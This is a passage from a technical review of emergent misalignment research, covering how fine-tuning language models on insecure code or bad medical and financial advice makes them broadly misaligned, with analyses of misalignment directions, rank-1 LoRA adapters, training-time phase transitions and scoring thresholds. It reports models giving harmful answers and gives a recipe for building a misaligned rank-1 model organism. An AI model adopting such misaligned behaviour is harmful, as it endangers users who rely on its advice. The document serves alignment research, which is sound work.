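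The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning, so the close prompts weren't already getting worse answers. The three advice datasets are close together in this space, and insecure code is far from them. On this account, the advice models have similar directions because their training sets are in the same region, and the directions would have looked less universal if the original comparison had included more varied data.

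The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the result from the best layer for each model, although the pattern holds across many layers. In the advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code correlations are better evidence because they don't have this confound.

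Distance also fails to predict how small changes in a question's wording affect the answers. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the evilness of the answers considerably, but its correlation with distance was only −0.12 to −0.06 in the three models tested. Projection onto the misalignment direction did better in two of them, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.69, and failed in the third. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to predict evilness reached 0.53 to 0.75. Distance seems to help explain which kinds of request are affected, but much less why one phrasing gets a worse answer than another.

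In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped in Qwen models before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them, at least at the last token of the prompt. Askin and colleagues support the account with behaviour alone. In their natural-language experiments, spread depended more on the task than on the topic, though models trained on bad advice were also strongly misaligned when tutoring, and models trained on bad tutoring were strongly misaligned when giving advice. In an artificial language, where they could control exactly how similar the tasks and topics were, changing the task sharply reduced the spread even when the topics were similar. Format therefore seems to involve more than the difference between code and prose.

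Their repair experiments, however, suggest that different fine-tunes may disturb something in common. Training a misaligned model on good examples of almost any task brought its misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. But this could also happen if training on any good examples restores the model's usual behaviour.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that models with emergent misalignment do not adopt a general evil persona. They compared models trained on insecure code with the same models under a system prompt telling them to be evil, using an unfiltered set of prompts. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the correlations for the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo, where the evil system prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, to 0.69 in Gemma. Even a clear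 difference would not rule out a persona that fine-tuning ties to certain kinds of request. Distance could determine how strongly a prompt activates a shared direction, in which case both accounts would be partly right. The near-zero similarities for insecure code are the main evidence against this possibility.

An unpublished comparison fits neither account well. In a 2025 draft on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared directions from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three clusters: two medical models, a finance and a sports model, and two models trained on profane and malicious responses. The two medical models, trained by different groups, had a similarity of 0.85, but similarities between clusters were near zero or negative. Medical and financial advice have the same format, so their directions should be similar under the format account. The draft deserves limited weight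 because it also describes a dominant shared component, which contradicts its conclusion. Still, it suggests that low similarity between directions doesn't mean a vector from one model will have little effect on another. Vectors from the profane and malicious models substantially affected the advice models, despite being nearly perpendicular to the medical direction, while vectors from the advice models had little effect in return.

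### Transfer between model families

All the comparisons so far are between models with the same base. Directions from different families can't be compared directly, because their residual streams have different widths and the individual dimensions don't correspond. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model*, addressed this with a learned translation. He took one small model, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) and fine-tuned all four on insecure code. He ran the same 115 prompts through each and fitted a linear map $W$ from one model's activations to another's:

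$$X_{\text{target}} \approx X_{\text{source}}W, \qquad v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{source}}W$$

Each row of $X$ is a model's activation on one prompt. The second equation applies the same map to the direction, which is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the last token of the prompt.

Within a single model, subtracting the direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting random vectors of the same length did almost nothing in three of the four models, but in Gemma the result depended on which random vector Syed drew. Adding the direction to the original models had little effect. The number of affected answers rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and did not rise in the others.

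Translated directions also appeared to work in 6 of the 12 ordered pairs of models, with reductions of 13 to 46 answers. But in all six, a random vector of the same length produced at least half the reduction, and Syed describes the effects as comparable. He concludes that the translated vectors disrupt the target model generally rather than acting specifically on its misalignment. The vectors' length may be part of the reason. Random vectors of the lengths used within each model had almost no effect on Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the translated vectors were probably much longer.

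The outcome measure also limits what we can conclude about misalignment from the experiment. Syed used a pattern-matching program to count answers containing code or references to insecure programming, so a harmless answer with a stray line of Python would count. The directions may therefore represent a habit of writing code more than an intention to do harm. A fairer test of convergence between families would use larger models trained on bad advice, where agreement within a family is strongest, and have a judge score the answers for harm.

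## Rank-1 adapters and the sudden change during training

Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the misalignment. The adapter consists of only two vectors, so researchers can follow it through training step by step to study how the model learns the misalignment, which comparing finished models doesn't reveal.

### One vector, scaled by one number per token

At rank 1, the matrices $B$ and $A$ in the LoRA formula shrink to a single column $b$ and a single row $a$. For an input $x$, the adapted matrix computes

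$$W'x = Wx + s\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

The product $a \cdot x$ is a single number, so the adapter adds a multiple of the same vector $b$ at every token. With $s = 1$ and $b = (1, -2)$, it adds $(3, -6)$ at a token where $a \cdot x = 3$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ at a token where $a \cdot x = -0.5$.

Turner and colleagues put the adapter on the down-projection, the output matrix of a layer's feed-forward block (MLP), whose output is added to the residual stream. This makes $b$ a direction in the residual stream, and the adapter works like steering with a strength that depends on the token. The input vector $a$ is in the space of the MLP's internal activations, so only $b$ can be compared with a misalignment direction.

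Adapters of higher rank are harder to read, for a reason that Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) set out in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so infinitely many sets of input and output vectors give exactly the same correction, and no individual vector has a meaning of its own. At rank 1, $M$ is just a non-zero number. It can change the lengths of $a$ and $b$ or flip their signs, but not turn them.

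We can know which vector the adapter adds without knowing what it represents. Masiak and colleagues point out that a single direction must carry everything the fine-tuning taught, so it will mix several things. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put rank-1 adapters on every projection matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to improve its reasoning, which gave them 448 numbers per token. They found individual adapter directions about as interpretable as MLP neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these numbers to separate them into cleaner features.

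A higher-rank adapter may still add only one vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to choose risky options consistently, then tested whether it recognised that it was a risk-taker. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1. None of the tasks used emergent misalignment data, but the results show that narrow training can produce broad effects by adding an almost constant vector.

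Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly. On some tasks, different random seeds gave quite dissimilar vectors with the same effect on behaviour, because later layers can turn different inputs into the same result. So the output vector of a misaligned adapter may not resemble the difference between mean activations, even if both cause misalignment.

### Epifano's rank-1 organism

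*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) gives the full recipe. Epifano adapts the down-projection of layer 24, halfway up Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 16 examples per step. At rank 1, the scaling factor $s$ equals LoRA's $\alpha$, which is 256 in Turner and colleagues' paper but 512 in the configuration they released. The difference could affect timing, since a larger $s$ gives the same small change in $a$ or $b$ a larger effect.

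The training data was half bad medical advice and half ordinary chat. After 857 steps, 28.5% of coherent answers to 56 standard questions were misaligned, and the rate ranged from 27.6% to 29.6% across three training runs. This is strong evidence that a rank-1 adapter is enough to produce misalignment, and the result doesn't depend on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked.

Epifano then either deleted some of the bad rows or replaced their answers with correct ones, keeping the number of training steps the same.

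| Share of bad rows changed | EM rate after deletion | EM rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad advice hardly helped, even though only a third of the remaining data was harmful. Including correct answers helped much more, and part of the benefit remained when they answered new medical questions. Replacing a quarter of the bad rows with correct answers to new questions gave 23.1%. In this range, the amount of bad advice seems to matter less than whether the data also contains good advice on the same subject.

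### The effect of rank

Drake and Eberstadt found that a larger adapter caused less misalignment than a single vector did when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

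Models with higher-rank adapters answered in code more often, but the decline also appears among prose answers, so the change in format doesn't explain it. The fine-tuned models' activations also shifted less towards the misalignment direction as rank rose. The cosine similarity between the shift and the direction was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

The differences between neighbouring ranks are less certain. In the same paper's main experiment, a rank-32 adapter gave 3.4%, not 5.1%, so differences of one or two percentage points may just reflect variation between runs. The pattern also appeared only in the largest model tested. In the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions, the EM rate stayed at about 2% or below at every rank.

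It also does not carry over to bad medical advice, which causes broad misalignment even in full fine-tuning, where every weight can change. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change from full fine-tuning on this data, misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept. So a rank-1 change can cause emergent misalignment, but ordinary training may spread the same misalignment over many directions.

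### Testing for a turn

Turner and colleagues also used the rank-1 adapter to look for a sudden change during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026), a speculative theory paper that reviews this work, reports that they found models of several families and sizes learning misalignment directions over a narrow window of training steps. The change appeared in the weights and in behaviour. Masiak and colleagues add that it showed up in the weights as a rotation of the adapter's output vector, which Turner and colleagues associated with the onset of misalignment.

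The test for such a rotation compares where the vector came from with where it goes next. Rao and colleagues, who follow Turner and colleagues' method, take the vector $v$ at step $t$ and at five steps on either side:

$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\right)$$

If the vector moves in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t = -1$. If it reverses direction, they point the same way and $c_t = 1$. For a right-angle turn, suppose the vector moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$. The differences are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their dot product is 0, so $c_t = 0$. In general, a turn through an angle $\theta$ gives $c_t = -\cos\theta$, so a 45-degree turn gives about −0.71.

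$c_t$ can be high without a turn if the vector has stopped moving and only jitters at random around a fixed point. Both differences then contain the same random error at step $t$, so they point partly the same way. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this makes $c_t$ about 0.5, which is higher than for a right-angle turn. Rao and colleagues therefore leave out steps where the vector has moved by less than a small cut-off. The test also doesn't measure how far the vector moves or whether the model's behaviour changes.

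Rotation may not be specific to harmful data either. Masiak and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Isayama and colleagues, who saw the same rotation when they trained on benign data. This may be because LoRA normally starts the output vector at zero, so the vector's first direction depends on whatever lowers the loss fastest. The vector may then turn once the model has learned that part of the task. If so, a turn would mark a new stage of learning, whether or not the data was harmful.

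### The failed replication

Rao and colleagues looked for the transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. One set of runs used a single rank-1 adapter and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

In the rank-1 run, $c_t$ spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase. Rao and colleagues report no correlation between this spike and the EM scores, and conclude that the transition doesn't reliably predict misalignment. But those scores come from a different run, which used rank-32 adapters and half the learning rate. There is no reason to expect a transition in one run to coincide with a change in behaviour in the other, so this part of the replication is weak.

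The comparison should use the rank-1 run's own scores. Rao and colleagues say that misalignment in that run rose as soon as the model trained on risky data, which may put the rise well before step 200. That would count against Turner and colleagues' interpretation, but Rao and colleagues don't compare the two curves.

Their other observations are more damaging. The spike didn't recur when they trained the model on risky advice a second time. Instead, $c_t$ rose and fell repeatedly in the later phases, whether the advice was good or bad. They also saw no clear peak in the gradient norm (the size of the gradient that drives each update), whereas Turner and colleagues did. These results fit Isayama and colleagues' finding that rotation occurs without harmful data, although a previously trained adapter may behave differently from a new one.

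Rao and colleagues also saw a sudden change in behaviour when just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair a misaligned model, which then resisted being misaligned again. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. How fast a model appears to change can therefore depend on a superficial feature of its training data, such as answer length.

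### When misalignment appears

Arnold and Lörch (2025) distinguished when the weights change from when behaviour changes. According to Truong, they tracked fine-tuning with several measures described in plain English and found that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour Arnold and Lörch measured, and that it deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

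This kind of delay is compatible with Turner and colleagues' narrow window. The effect of a rank-1 adapter depends on the direction of $b$ and on the size of $s\,b\,(a \cdot x)$. The direction could settle early, before the size is large enough to change the model's answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar order of events in much larger models. They trained models on insecure code for 40 steps and, for each run, found the last checkpoint at which the model was not significantly less aligned than the same model trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by that checkpoint (range 75 to 100%). In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the difference in alignment stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

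The 93% figure means only that the model learns most of the task before misalignment becomes detectable. A significance test can miss a small early effect, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes the test makes the onset look as late as possible. The order also seems less clear when the training data is closer to the test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misalignment from medical training was harder to separate from the task, and that early stopping avoided the spread to untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

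Nadaf found a much earlier effect with a finer measure. He calculated the first update that training on insecure code would make to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then measured how it would change the probability of prewritten misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, on questions unrelated to code. The update would raise this relative probability, by slightly more than the first update from the educational version of the same code. The size of the effect on each group of questions predicted how far the model's preference between the two kinds of answer later moved, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was as strong at step 20 as at step 375.

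This doesn't mean that emergent misalignment begins at the first step, because most of the effect reflects something that any text does to these probabilities. The difference between insecure and educational code was only about 7% of the pull they shared. Ordinary chat data pulled harder towards the misaligned answers than insecure code did, and insecure code with mismatched prompts and answers pulled harder still. Nadaf's result and Schreiber and Goldstein's can both be right, because a small preference can form at once and not show in the model's answers until much later.

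### Whether the threshold creates the jump

An EM rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment, so it can rise suddenly even when scores fall gradually. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls by 10 points every 20 training steps. The EM rate is 0.1% when the average is 60, 2% at 50, 16% at 40, 50% at 30 and 84% at 20. Most of this increase happens in the 40 steps when the average falls from 40 to 20, even though the average falls at a constant speed.

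A judge that tends to give round numbers makes this worse, which is one reason Nadaf relies mainly on the probabilities of prewritten answers. Rao and colleagues raise the same concern and cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models only because the tests use discontinuous scores.

When Nadaf injected the persona direction and raised its strength in equal steps, the EM rate barely changed at first and then climbed steeply. This suggests that a rank-1 adapter whose output grew steadily along a similar direction could look harmless for much of training and then misalign the model quickly, without any sudden change in the weights.

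The threshold can't explain all of the sudden change. The rotation test uses no judge, so the rotation in the weights is real even if its meaning is unclear. Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores rather than the share below a cut-off, and DeepSeek-V3.1 still got sharply worse after step 8. But an average score can also jump when the underlying change is smooth, because a model's answer can switch from good to bad once the bad continuation becomes slightly more likely. To show that the learning itself is sudden, researchers would need to track the probabilities of good and bad continuations at closely spaced checkpoints, and compare them with those of a model trained on harmless data.

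### Why training finds the broad solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked in 2026 why a model that learns to give bad medical advice also becomes misaligned on other subjects. As Epifano summarises their answer, a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay aligned elsewhere, but training finds this narrow solution only with an added KL penalty. The broad solution is more stable and more efficient.

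KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the fine-tuned model's predictions from the original model's. With the penalty, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the penalty has. If the penalty applies to questions outside the training topic, the model can still learn the bad medical advice, but any change elsewhere adds to its loss. Without the penalty, nothing in the training data counts against broad misalignment, so training can settle on whichever solution fits the bad advice most easily. Drake and Eberstadt describe the 2026 result in similar terms, with broad misalignment as the solution that has the lower loss.

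Zhang and colleagues provide some independent support. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to push training towards other solutions, but found no strong runs that were better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. They searched in only one setting, and failing to find a schedule that works doesn't rule one out.

Insecure code is again an exception. Qwen2.5-32B, fully fine-tuned on this data, learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned, even though Drake and Eberstadt used no KL penalty. Their checkpoints showed no temporary period of broad misalignment either, so the model seems to have learned the narrow solution directly. They suggest that a low-rank adapter is too constrained to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so amplifying an existing persona is an easier way to fit the data, whereas full fine-tuning can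 build that mechanism because every weight is free to change. They also suggest that bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that learning it causes broad misalignment even in full fine-tuning.
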